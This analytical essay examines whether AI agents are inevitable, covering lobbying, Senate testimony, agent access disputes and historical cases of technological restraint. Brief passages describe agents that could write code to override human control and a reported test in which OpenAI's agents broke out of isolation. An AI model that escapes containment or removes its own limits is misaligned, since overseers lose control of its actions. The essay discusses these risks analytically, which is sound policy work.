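The AI Now Institute also notes that the same politicians supported state intervention on the industry's behalf. Technology lobbyists joined fossil-fuel companies in telling Congress that America's lead in innovation depended on faster permits for energy projects. Google, facing a possible break-up in an antitrust case, was preparing to argue that a break-up would harm national security.

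This sequence is good evidence that companies' enthusiasm for rules varied with the political climate, but weaker evidence that talk of inevitability changed the law. Opponents of SB 1047 mostly argued that the bill would be costly, which assumes that a law can slow AI or drive it out of California. Newsom's stated reason for the veto was that a bill covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

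### What witnesses told the Senate

Leach studied six hearings held by a Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, on subjects from general rules for AI to election deepfakes. Leach classified the witnesses by the interests they represented, then sorted passages of about three lines by theme. Three ideas recurred in the testimony of industry witnesses and in the senators' remarks: AI will bring enormous benefits, AI is inevitable, and American AI companies advance American values.

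William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told the third hearing that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle", because anyone can read the published algorithms and send software anywhere in the world. That is true of software that is already published, but much less true of the next generation of leading models, whose developers need huge numbers of the chips that Nvidia sells. Leach pairs Dally's remark with one by Senator Cory Booker, who also said there was no way to put the genie back. Booker spoke at the first hearing, so he did not get the phrase from Dally's testimony.

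Leach's most important example is Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman. Blumenthal said of the pause in AI development that some experts wanted, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared the industry to a gold rush with no rules and few law enforcers. Leach concludes that belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to rule out laws that would slow AI or meaningfully shape it. That seems right about slowing AI but too strong about shaping it. Two months later Blumenthal and a Republican colleague, Josh Hawley, proposed requiring developers of the most advanced models to get a licence. He had given up on a pause but still wanted regulation. Congress has not passed the licensing scheme.

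The industry's dominance of the hearings is also less clear than Leach suggests. In the paper's text, industry representatives hold ten of sixteen places, but the appendix lists 21 witnesses, eight classed simply as industry and another five as partly or formerly industry. Witnesses with a background in industry did not necessarily defend it. The latter five include Yoshua Bengio, who had signed an open letter calling for a pause, and Margaret Mitchell, who later joined colleagues in arguing against building fully autonomous agents.

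Leach points out a contradiction in the testimony of industry witnesses, who said that AI was inevitable but also that heavy regulation would make it stagnate. The two claims are consistent only if they mean that somebody will certainly build advanced AI, but heavy regulation could keep Americans from building it first. The argument against regulation then depends on how much a particular rule would shorten the American lead. If American companies are nine months ahead, a rule that delays them by one month leaves them eight months ahead. A senator can weigh that delay against the rule's benefits, which would be pointless if regulation could not affect the outcome.

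### Fourteen texts by AI executives

*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) studies published writing by people who direct AI's development or funding. Pérez-Urbina identified 19 such people, including the heads of the leading AI companies and partners at venture capital firms. He selected the seven who had written most on the subject and took two texts by each, published between 2017 and 2025.

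Pérez-Urbina was looking for excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems. He labelled sentences that expressed such trust or contradicted it, and gave the more central ideas a weight of 2 and the others 1. He then added up the points per 1,000 words and calculated two scores:

adherence = points for − points against

balance = the smaller of the two ÷ (points for + points against)

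For example, suppose a 2,000-word essay has six sentences that present technology as the main engine of progress, worth 2 points each, and four that put efficiency first, worth 1 point each. That is 16 points for the doctrine, or 8 per 1,000 words. If its replies to critics add 2 points per 1,000 words and it has 5 points against the doctrine per 1,000 words, its adherence is 5 (10 minus 5) and its balance is one third (5 out of 15). An essay with no points against the doctrine would have a balance of zero.

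Ten of the 14 texts promised a near-utopian future and presented technology as the main or inevitable driver of progress. Five of the seven authors became more favourable to the doctrine over time. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, wrote a balanced article in favour of regulation in 2020 and a one-sided celebration of innovation in 2025. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft became less favourable, and essays by him and by Amodei contradicted the idea that technology inevitably drives progress. Both men had as much to gain from AI as the other executives, so an executive's interests do not reliably predict what he will say about inevitability.

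Pérez-Urbina used one label for sentences that call technology the essential, primary or inevitable engine of progress, so the ten texts cannot all be counted as examples of the inevitability claim. An author can think technology essential to progress without thinking that any particular machine is bound to exist. The study's weights also cause problems with writing about safety. An executive who acknowledges a risk earns 1 point against the doctrine, but if he then proposes a technical remedy, he earns 2 points for it. Someone who warned that agents might disobey their users and called for alignment research would therefore be scored as a believer in technology's supremacy. This affects one of the study's main findings, that 13 of the 14 texts followed an admission of risk with a reply favourable to technology. Some of those replies were evasions, but others may have been sensible proposals.

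Pérez-Urbina says he has not shown that any of this writing affected society. He suggests experiments or surveys to test whether it changes the minds of voters and policymakers.

### Critics who help the industry

*Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (Vertesi, boyd and colleagues, 2026) argues that some criticism of AI strengthens the companies it targets. In its account, scholars and journalists debate what AI is or how safe it is while a small group of companies and investors gains control of chips, data centres and capital. The paper calls the topics that distract them "decoys". Some are deliberate, while others come from people who sincerely want to restrain the industry.

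Inevitability is one of their five decoys. Companies can keep changing the date they predict for AGI without giving up the claim that it is coming. If a town blocks a data centre, they can describe the setback as a reason to invest more. Well-meaning opponents can also reinforce the claim. If a council invites residents to discuss how an AI agent should answer questions about housing benefit, they may improve its answers, but by taking part they help to establish that the council will have an agent.

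In May 2023 Altman asked senators for a new agency to license AI developers. Vertesi and colleagues see AI regulation as another decoy, and compare Altman's request to the conduct of railway owners who discovered that they could help write laws that worked against newcomers. They would prefer stronger competition law, higher taxes on capital gains and fewer tax loopholes for investors. They also prefer the EU's Digital Markets Act, which limits how dominant companies treat other businesses, to its AI Act, which often leaves companies to assess the risks of their own systems.

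The argument is conceptual and has not been checked against a set of cases. It also risks counting anything a company does against it, since opposing a rule is treated as protecting profits and requesting one as planting a decoy. The proposed remedies suggest a way to test it. If the argument is right, AI companies would be expected to welcome rules about how models behave and resist rules about ownership, competition and tax. A company lobbying for its own break-up would be good evidence against the argument.

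Critics have interests too. Vertesi and colleagues themselves report that in 2023 many academics and campaign groups had to present their work as contributing to AI or criticizing it to get funding. A campaigner who depends on such grants has a reason to find that the industry is deceiving people. Having such an interest doesn't make either the campaigner or Mechanize wrong.

Criticism of a claim based on its promoters' motives is weakest when the critic has to guess those motives. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI executives with the tobacco executives who met at a New York hotel in 1953 and decided to respond to evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives talk about the end of civilisation to distract governments from discrimination and deepfakes. He bases this partly on timing. European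 and American policy documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks, but by September 2023 the president of the European Commission was repeating the warning. She later pushed to weaken the AI Act.

Kayser-Bril has no record of a decision like the one in 1953, and writes that the executives "more likely" just saw how well the story worked. His first example also fits poorly. Musk signed the open letter of March 2023 calling for a pause, but Pérez-Urbina found that the other 18 members of his executive elite did not. It would be odd for an industry to launch a strategy that nearly all its leaders declined to join. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic did sign a shorter warning two months later, which fits better. But the final AI Act placed extra duties on developers of the most powerful general models, so the new worries added to regulation in one respect,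 even if they weakened it elsewhere.

### The calls for limits in 2026

In 2026 people inside the AI companies began asking for limits on their own work. In July, staff at several of them signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". In September OpenAI asked for mandatory national safety rules, and Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate on safety standards, and that countries cooperate on the most dangerous capabilities. Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, quickly endorsed the idea.

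The industry's warnings met "political intransigence" in Washington, according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Trump said the United States would not put on the brakes. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Washington scrambles to meet calls for AI guardrails*. At the end of September, Trump and six technology executives, including Altman, Amodei and Musk, signed a voluntary accord instead. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), most of its measures are also voluntary, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, though it left room for later regulation.

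The executives broke only partly with talk of inevitability. A person who asks governments to slow every company down must think that governments can do it, and Barnett and colleagues' argument gives little reason to expect that they will. But "pacing" is about when AI arrives, and even Barnett and colleagues accept that people can affect that. Someone could agree with everything Amodei proposed and still believe that fully autonomous agents are certain to exist by 2060.

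On the other reading, the companies wanted to shape rules they expected to face anyway. Vice President JD Vance said their pleas for regulation seemed like "a bit of a Trojan horse". TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* notes that no company had named a model it would delay because of the initiative, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had both released new models that month, although Anthropic had paused some of its riskier training and testing. TechRadar also asks whether rules designed with the largest companies would burden smaller ones. A £5 million audit, for example, would take 0.05% of revenue at a company with revenue of £10 billion, but 10% at one with revenue of £50 million.

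How strongly the calls support the claim that the danger is real depends partly on which reading is right. Suppose limits cost a company money, so it would ask for strict ones 30% of the time if its models were dangerous but only 5% of the time if they were safe. Someone who initially thought the danger was 50% likely to be real should raise that to about 86% after the company asks for limits. But if limits also keep out competitors, the company might ask for them 25% of the time even with safe models, and the estimate should rise only to about 55%. The July statement is probably better evidence than the executives' essays, because many employees own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable, and few plan their company's lobbying.

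The details of a bill could help distinguish the two readings. A company that mainly wants to keep out rivals should oppose an exemption for small developers, while one that mainly fears its own models has little reason to oppose it. SB 1047 applied only to the largest companies, and much of the industry still fought it. Some provisions fit both readings. One proposal before the House in September would have suspended antitrust law so that AI companies could work together on safety. Amodei's plan for coordination might need such a waiver, but companies could also use one to divide up the market.

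The calls continued after the accord. On 2 December, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all pleaded for strict limits on the same day. A company that wanted only the appearance of oversight could have stopped at the voluntary accord, so the pleas are some evidence of sincerity. But Democrats had by then won control of the next Congress, which gave every company a reason to help draft the bills. The AI Now Institute's account of 2023 to 2025, in which companies' views followed political power, would explain the December pleas well. It explains the September pleas less well, because a hostile president and his party controlled Washington at the time, although the companies may have been looking ahead to the election.

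AP reports that after questioning Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, Senator Elizabeth Warren said his actions showed why he could not be trusted and why Congress had to pass laws. Distrust of an executive is a fair objection to a voluntary accord, which would depend on his promises, but Congress would still have to decide what the law should require. AP adds that it is still unclear how much oversight the companies would accept.

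The events of 2026 also complicate the criticism that the industry uses inevitability against regulation. In September the leading companies were asking for rules, while the Speaker of the House used the race with China as a reason not to pass them quickly. He may have absorbed the argument from years of industry testimony, as Leach's study would suggest. He may also have had other reasons, since AP notes that Trump, his party's leader, sees the industry as an engine of the American stock market. Either way, executives who changed their minds about regulation could not simply withdraw an argument that politicians had adopted.

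Such calls can leave much undecided. BOL News reports that in November Amodei accepted that restrictions might be needed on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. He said Anthropic did not expect it to be safe for Claude, its AI model, to build successive leading models entirely by itself, but he did not say what the limits should be. Until a law or an agreement sets them, people at Anthropic will decide how much of the next model Claude may build. In its filing for a public share sale, Anthropic told investors that each version of Claude speeds up the development of the next, and that Claude produced more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September.

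## Which decisions about agents the claim hides

The claim that AI agents are inevitable leaves out the people who decide what those agents may do. Before a model that predicts text can become an agent that pays a household's bills, people in several organisations have to make choices, most of which could go either way.

| Decision | Who takes it | What they might choose |
|---|---|---|
| Training on long tasks | The AI developer | Reward the model for finishing a day's programming alone, or for stopping to ask when the instructions are unclear |
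| Permission to run code or spend money | The firm that sells the agent, then the customer | Let the agent read invoices, or let it pay them too |
| Approval steps | The seller and the customer | Ask a person about every payment, about payments over £500, or about none |
| Default settings | The seller | Leave approvals on until the user turns them off, or the reverse |
| Admission of outside agents | Shops, banks, airlines | Block them, charge them for access, or welcome them |
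| Liability | Legislatures, courts, and firms that write contracts | Make the developer, the seller or the user pay for an agent's mistakes |
| Public procurement | Ministries, councils, hospitals | Buy any agent that works, or only agents that keep a full record of their actions |

Default settings may affect more people than anything else in the table. In 2001 the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a large American company that had begun to enrol new employees in its pension plan unless they objected. Participation rose from 49% to 86%, although employees were as free to refuse as before. If users of agents behave similarly and a company sells its agent with approvals switched off, many of its customers will let the agent act unsupervised, most of them without having thought about it.

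Public buyers can influence the products everyone else uses. In 1993 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy computers that met the Energy Star standard for saving electricity. Within a few years most new computers met it, since manufacturers had little reason to design a separate machine for the government. A health service that bought only agents that keep full records might have a similar effect on hospital software.

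### The argument against full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to decide against building fully autonomous agents. They identified 14 values at stake, such as privacy, efficiency and safety, from statements about agents in research, product descriptions, industry surveys and news articles, and examined how more autonomy would affect each one. Some risks, such as factual errors in a drafted email, exist at every level of autonomy, while others grow with it. For five of the values, including efficiency, they found that more autonomy could bring both more benefit and more risk.

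Security risks best illustrate why they single out the top level. Developers can stop a lower-level agent from contacting third parties, for example, but an agent that writes its own code may create a way to do so that its developers didn't anticipate. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that actions that seem safe separately can be harmful in combination. A company might reasonably let an agent read its files and send email, and then find that it has emailed a trade secret to a supplier.

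The whole argument runs roughly as follows.

1. The more control people give to an agent, the greater the risks to people.
2. An agent that can write and run code beyond preset limits could override human control.
3. Agents over which people keep some control offer a better balance of benefits and risks.
4. Full autonomy has no clear benefit.
5. So developers should not build fully autonomous agents.

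In their claim about partial control, Mitchell and colleagues do not estimate how much of the benefit a partly autonomous agent keeps. They say the balance depends on the agent's degree of autonomy, its tasks and how people oversee it.

Mitchell and colleagues' conclusion assumes that developers can refrain, which Barnett and colleagues accept for any single firm. People can also have a duty not to do something that others will certainly do. For example, the certainty that some people will shoplift next year does not excuse a shoplifter. The inevitability claim therefore does not refute Mitchell and colleagues' advice to a particular developer. It could defeat the purpose of the advice, though, because a developer who refrains protects hardly anyone if another firm releases the same agent a month later.

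### Does full autonomy have a benefit?

The premise that full autonomy has no clear benefit is hard to reconcile with some of Mitchell and colleagues' own findings. They write that each higher level of autonomy gives users more assistance, and that accurate systems could make people more efficient as autonomy increases. The premise is most plausible if it applies only to the last step, from an agent that works within limits to one that can write code to get past them.

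The productivity argument for agents mostly supports the earlier steps, because a multi-step agent can already work without waiting for a person. The argument would refute Mitchell and colleagues only if a firm gained from letting the agent exceed its limits.

Whether full autonomy pays for a firm can depend on a decision about liability. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 tasks a month and gets stuck on 100 of them because it lacks some function. Staff finish those at £20 each. A fully autonomous agent would write the missing function itself for 80 of them, saving £1,600, but would also have a 1 in 1,000 chance each month of causing a £3 million disaster, such as wiping customers' records. The expected loss is £3,000 a month, so full autonomy loses money overall. But if the firm would bear only a third of the loss and its customers the rest, the firm's expected cost is £1,000 and full autonomy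 earns it £600 a month.

The firm also has a cheaper option. If 70 of the 100 stuck tasks involve the same supplier's website, a programmer can write one function for that website and a manager can approve it once. The agent could draft the function, provided a person checks it before it runs. Thirty tasks would remain, and at the same success rate, full autonomy would save only £480 more a month.

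This option works badly when the obstacles are always new. A program defending a network against an attacker who changes methods every minute can't wait for a manager. The premise is probably right about invoices, but Mitchell and colleagues have not shown that it holds for work like network defense. They end with a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems. That is a strong reason to keep people in charge of rare decisions that would be catastrophic if wrong, but a weak reason to have them check thousands of small decisions a day.

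### Who counts as the agent

Timaite and Castelle's view that people grant agency to one another draws on linguistic anthropology, which divides agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility is the ability to control one's behaviour, design it for a purpose and anticipate how others will react. Accountability depends on other people, who may praise or blame someone for an action, accept their right to take it, or hold them to a duty. Timaite and Castelle examined six definitions of an agent from 1990s AI research. All six included control, but only one included any form of accountability.

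One of their examples is the driverless car. California gave Cruise, owned by General Motors, permission to run cars without drivers, and withdrew it in 2023 after one of the cars dragged a pedestrian. The cars were then no longer allowed to drive themselves, even if their software had not changed.

Timaite and Castelle call it "agency washing" when a company shifts blame onto its product to avoid liability. Air Canada tried something close to this after its chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the idea and ordered the airline to pay about C$800.

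In a 2023 commentary on the "thingness" of AI, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman argues that even critics talk about AI as though it were one well-defined thing, and that this helps to attract further investment in it. She would prefer critics to examine particular techniques, where people use them and with what effects. On her approach, the question of whether "AI agents" are inevitable is too vague to answer until somebody specifies which software is meant, what it can access and on whose authority it acts.

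All this is good evidence that people decide who answers for an agent's actions, and that a company's description of its product does not settle the matter. It does not show that a system acting without approval is harmless, or that it will do only what somebody has authorized. If an agent empties a savings account, the money is gone even if the customer, the bank and the developer disagree about who did it.

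People can also adopt agents without being able to hold them accountable. Timaite and Castelle predicted that 2025 would not be "the year of the AI agent", partly because it would seem absurd to blame an agent or exchange gifts with one. But the millions of users of coding agents show that people readily use software they would never exchange gifts with.

### Which firms let agents in

An American lawsuit depended on who is acting when an AI agent buys something. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet, whose agent can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things. According to FashionUnited's *US judge bans AI bot from shopping on Amazon*, Amazon installed a technical block in August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got round it. Amazon sued in November.

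In March 2026 a federal judge barred Perplexity's AI shopping agent, Comet, from Amazon customers' accounts. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered them "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (Search Engine Journal, *Amazon Wins Preliminary Injunction Against Perplexity’s Comet*). Amazon then lost the injunction on appeal. The appeals court disagreed about who was accessing the site, holding that the user, not Perplexity, accesses it through the agent (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*).

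But Amazon kept other agents out. In September it blocked Meta's assistant Muse, saying that Muse appeared to capture and store customers' login details, according to PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents*. In October JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, said that outside agents could not act in its customers' accounts. The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026) explains that an agent can still read some data, such as a balance, through an authorised data-sharing service, but can't send money or pay a bill.

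United Airlines went further in November with new terms that forbid outside agents from booking or changing tickets without the airline's permission, even under a traveller's supervision. United will cancel such bookings without notice, according to Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights*.

All three companies gave security as a reason, and handing an agent a bank password is risky. They also had money at stake. Amazon earned $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, and a customer who orders through Comet sees no sponsored results. Bank shares had come under pressure in September over concern that agents would move savings to accounts that pay more interest. United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, said he didn't want to create "another middleman".

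Other firms made deals. Walmart has partnered with Meta, and the travel sites Expedia and Booking work with OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *United Airlines moves to block AI agents from its platform*. Southwest Airlines lets customers search for flights inside ChatGPT but sends them to its own website to pay. JPMorgan had an earlier dispute with Plaid, which connects apps to bank accounts. The dispute ended when Plaid agreed to pay for access.

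A traveller with one agent may therefore find that it can compare fares at Southwest but can't handle a booking at United, and neither result follows from what the model can do. In an opinion piece for The Journal, Steve Dempsey objects to leaving such matters to private agreements between companies. He argues that people can instruct an accountant to examine their finances, so they should be able to instruct software to do the same, under common standards.

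The refusals are much weaker evidence that firms might do without agents altogether. JPMorgan uses agents internally and is testing its own tool that moves customers' money to earn more interest. Airbnb will start releasing an AI travel agent in 2027, according to PYMNTS's *United Blocks AI Agents as Airbnb and OpenAI Build Their Own*. These companies mostly want to choose whose agents deal with their customers.

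Refusing agents has also cost companies little so far. Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights* reports that Uber handled 320 million trips and deliveries in the week of Halloween, and that agents accounted for 500 food orders and four rides, fewer than two in a million. If agents brought in a fifth of all orders and Walmart was getting them, Amazon would find it much harder to refuse them.

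### Control in deployment

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think decisions like these will largely determine how much control people keep. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they reject technological determinism and distinguish the invention of AI methods from the slower work of building products and fitting them into organisations. They compare AI to electricity, from which factories gained little for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, until owners redesigned their buildings and reorganised work.

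They complain that discussions of control concentrate on two extremes, trusting the model to behave well and having a person approve everything it does. They doubt that the second can last, because in most settings, they write, the person becomes a rubber stamp or the system is "outcompeted by a less safe solution". They prefer methods in between, such as regular audits, monitoring that alerts a person to unusual events, access only to what a task requires, and actions that people can reverse. A bank could delay an agent's payments by an hour so that a customer could cancel a mistaken one without having to approve the rest.

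Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to keep AI under control mainly because of market forces, with regulation in support, since poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. Their main evidence is the driverless car industry. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, leads it. Uber had a lax safety culture and sold its driverless unit, while Cruise fell behind after losing its permit. But a handful of companies is a small sample, and it is easy to tell whose car crashed. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that markets did worse with social media, where it is hard to prove what caused a harm. Agents could resemble either industry. A customer will probably notice a missing £500, but may never notice that an agent favours hotels that pay its maker a commission.

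Their account also gives too little weight to what happens before deployment. Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts* mentions the July 2026 breach of servers at Hugging Face, where Mitchell and colleagues wrote their paper. METR, a research group that tests AI models, reported in August that OpenAI's agents had broken in during a test of their hacking skills, when they were supposed to be isolated. No shop or bank could have prevented this by refusing to deploy an agent, because the relevant decisions were OpenAI's decisions about training and testing.

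### Can people choose every step but not the destination?

A defender of the inevitability claim can accept everything in the table and still deny that people are free to do without autonomous agents. The defender can argue that each step towards autonomy benefits whoever takes it, so people will keep taking such steps. On this view, people can decide how, when and on what terms agents become more autonomous, but nobody is in a position to decide whether they do.

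The reply holds only if every step saves the firm money, including the last. Suppose a firm makes 1,000 payments a month and a clerk spends five minutes checking each, which takes 83 hours. If a fifth of the payments exceed £500, checking only those saves 67 hours. If 2% exceed £5,000, checking only those saves another 15. Dropping the remaining 20 checks saves less than two hours and exposes the firm to its largest losses. If those 20 payments average £20,000 and the agent gets one in 1,000 wrong, the firm can expect to lose £400 a month by not checking them, far more than the clerk's time is worth.

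If better agents cut the error rate to one in 100,000, the expected loss would fall to £4 a month, and the firm would sensibly drop the checks. But this calculation leaves out errors that many firms make together. If a fraudster found a trick that worked on every copy of a popular agent, thousands of firms that had each accepted a £4 risk could lose money on the same day. Dropping the checks would then benefit each firm individually, but everybody would be worse off because so many firms had done it.

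Steps that are profitable for one firm can hurt another that has the power to block them, as Perplexity discovered at Amazon. This slows the process, though perhaps not for long. In ABC Money's *Dimon says JPMorgan will not let outside AI agents into customer accounts* (2026), Theo Wasserberg, an executive at the financial software company Embat, calls the banks' caution "the necessary first chapter" of adoption. He compares it to earlier financial services that began with narrow permissions and became routine within a few years. He has an interest in that outcome, but the comparison is reasonable. Even so, he expects agents to act under a mandate with defined limits, double approvals and a record of who authorised what, which would rule out an agent that could get around its mandate.

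The reply best describes what happens when nobody makes the larger decision. In 1966 the economist Alfred Kahn described how Ithaca, in New York State, lost its passenger trains. Travellers chose the car, the bus or the plane one journey at a time, and the railway closed for lack of revenue, although it had been the only reliable way out of town in bad weather. Kahn called this the tyranny of small decisions. Travellers never got to vote on keeping the railway, but residents could have kept it with a subsidy if somebody had asked them in time. The equivalent for fully autonomous agents would be a law against releasing software that can remove its own limits. A legislature could pass such a law and still leave most other decisions about agents to firms and users.

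## What technologies held back in the past show

Critics of the inevitability claim often point out that legislatures have banned some technologies and that people have abandoned others without any law. The newsletter Obsolete cites this history in arguing that "no technology is inevitable, not even something as tempting as AGI".

Barnett and colleagues reply that such technologies were easy to give up because they had good substitutes or offered no quick advantage. They propose nuclear weapons and strong encryption as harder tests. The United States failed to contain strong encryption in the 1990s.

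### Two collections of cases

Matthijs Maas, who studies law and the governance of AI, has made the broadest collection of cases. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the legal website Verfassungsblog, he defines restraint as a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing a technology, or at least on deploying it. He says his working list has about 160 candidates, many of which need much more analysis. The candidates include Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, and OGAS, a Soviet computer network that officials cancelled.

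The list also includes long delays, some of them accidental. Weavers worked for about 5,000 years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, apparently because nobody had thought of it sooner. That delay doesn't show whether people can refuse a technology they want. Mechanised sawmills are a more useful example, because a mistaken belief that Parliament had outlawed them was enough to deter English investors for centuries.

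Maas finds that treaties, public opinion and concern about risks explain only a few of the cases. In others, officials fought among themselves or thought the technology would cost too much. He concludes that people should be slightly more optimistic about restraint, but he doesn't claim that restraining AI would be easy or wise.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses a narrower criterion. For its Resisted Technological Temptations Project, researchers look for cases in which someone might have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harms to others. That would include a drug company that could profit from deliberately infecting vaccine volunteers but refrains because ethics boards object, though not an airline that rejects a supersonic jet because it burns too much fuel.

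AI Impacts had investigated three cases by late 2023, according to its *Incentivized technologies not pursued*. One was geoengineering, specifically spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. It might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, but opposition from scientists and campaigners has blocked even small experiments. The others were nuclear power and vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose. AI Impacts estimates that such trials could have saved trillions of dollars during the covid pandemic, though this depends on how much sooner the vaccines would have arrived, which is hard to know.

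Rick Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, concludes that social norms can deter people from pursuing very valuable technologies, especially when regulators enforce them. Regulators are blamed when something they approve goes wrong but get little credit when it works, so they have a reason to refuse. His biggest doubt is whether anyone was really tempted to pursue these technologies. For example, cooling the planet would benefit billions of people, but no company could charge them for it.

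Both collections consist of technologies that somebody held back or delayed, so we can't use either to estimate how often restraint succeeds. Having 160 successes would be impressive if people had tried 200 times, but not if they had tried 10,000. Barnett and colleagues mostly chose failures, so their examples have the opposite defect.

Maas reports that states undertook or considered about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, so 71% to 76% of those programmes did not lead to an arsenal that still exists. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. Some of the abandoned programmes were little more than studies, but restraint was still much more common than he had feared.

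### Seven cases compared

The table compares seven well-known cases by the features that matter most in the dispute. The entries on advantage and detection are rough judgements.

| Technology | Size and speed of the advantage | Substitutes | Capable actors | Ease of detection | How long restraint lasted | Delayed or prevented? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Small; takes decades | Other ways of having children | Probably dozens of laboratories | Hard before a birth | Since 1997 | Delayed so far; no confirmed birth |
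| Heritable gene editing | Small at first; takes a generation | Embryo screening, for most inherited diseases | Many laboratories | Hard unless somebody talks | 2015 to 2018, and mostly since | Delayed, with one known breach |
| Biological weapons | Uncertain; fast | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Dozens of states | Very hard | Treaty in force since 1975; the Soviet Union cheated throughout | Limited, not prevented |
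| Nuclear power | Moderate; takes years to build | Coal, gas, water, and now wind and sun | About 30 countries run reactors | Very easy | In Italy since 1990, in Germany since 2023 | Prevented in a few countries so far |
| Nuclear weapons | Very large; immediate | An ally's protection, for some states | Dozens of states | Fairly easy | For most states, since the treaty of 1970 or earlier | Spread slowed; nine states have them |
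| Supersonic airliners | Small; saves a few hours | Ordinary jets | A few manufacturers | Very easy | US ban on overland flights from 1973; president ordered its repeal in 2025 | Concorde flew from 1976 to 2003; successors delayed |
| Strong encryption | Large; immediate | Weaker encryption | Anyone with a computer | Almost impossible | Under ten years after free software appeared in 1991 | Delayed in exported products |

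Human cloning is a weak example for the critics, partly because cloning is still unsafe. The scientists who cloned Dolly the sheep got one live lamb from 277 attempts. Trying the same with women would cause many miscarriages, and the customer would eventually get a baby with no obvious advantage over any other.

Heritable gene editing shows that a few people can break a norm. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to make edited babies before researchers had settled the safety questions and society had broadly agreed. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born later. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. Nobody is known to have repeated the experiment since,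 so punishing him may have deterred others.

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the most worrying precedent. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union was among the first countries to sign the 1972 treaty banning them. Soviet leaders then secretly expanded their programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, many in institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a violation but learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

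The treaty had no inspections, and a laboratory that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons. Korzekwa names the Soviet programme as the best example of a government doing in secret what most people consider wrong. The programme is also evidence against the view that states give up only weapons they don't want. Nixon's advisers thought biological weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, but Soviet leaders wanted them despite having a nuclear arsenal too.

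American encryption controls failed differently, because the government could not contain something people could copy. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that encrypts email, and it soon spread abroad. Barnett and colleagues write that the United States prosecuted developers, but prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and never charged him. His supporters later exported the program's code legally as printed books and scanned the pages in Europe. The government relaxed most of its controls in 2000. Until then, American companies had to sell weakened encryption overseas, so the policy did delay good security for many ordinary users.

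### Were they all easy cases?

The table mostly supports Barnett and colleagues. It includes no technology that offered a large, immediate advantage, had no substitutes, and was still successfully held back worldwide. Germany gave up nuclear power, but the financial cost was small for a country its size. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) cites an estimate that closing half of Germany's reactors cost $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and caused 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. The benefits, from less waste and a lower risk of accidents, came to $0.2 billion. The deaths are a serious harm, but the financial cost is less than 0.1% of Germany's annual output.

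AI Impacts makes a similar estimate for the United States. Americans use about 4 billion megawatt-hours of electricity a year. If a fifth of that came from nuclear plants instead of coal, and if better regulation made nuclear power $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal, the saving would be

0.2 × 4 billion × $20 = $16 billion a year

That is about 4% of what Americans spend on electricity. If Barnett and colleagues are even roughly right about what agents able to do most jobs could do, a country that gave them up would lose far more.

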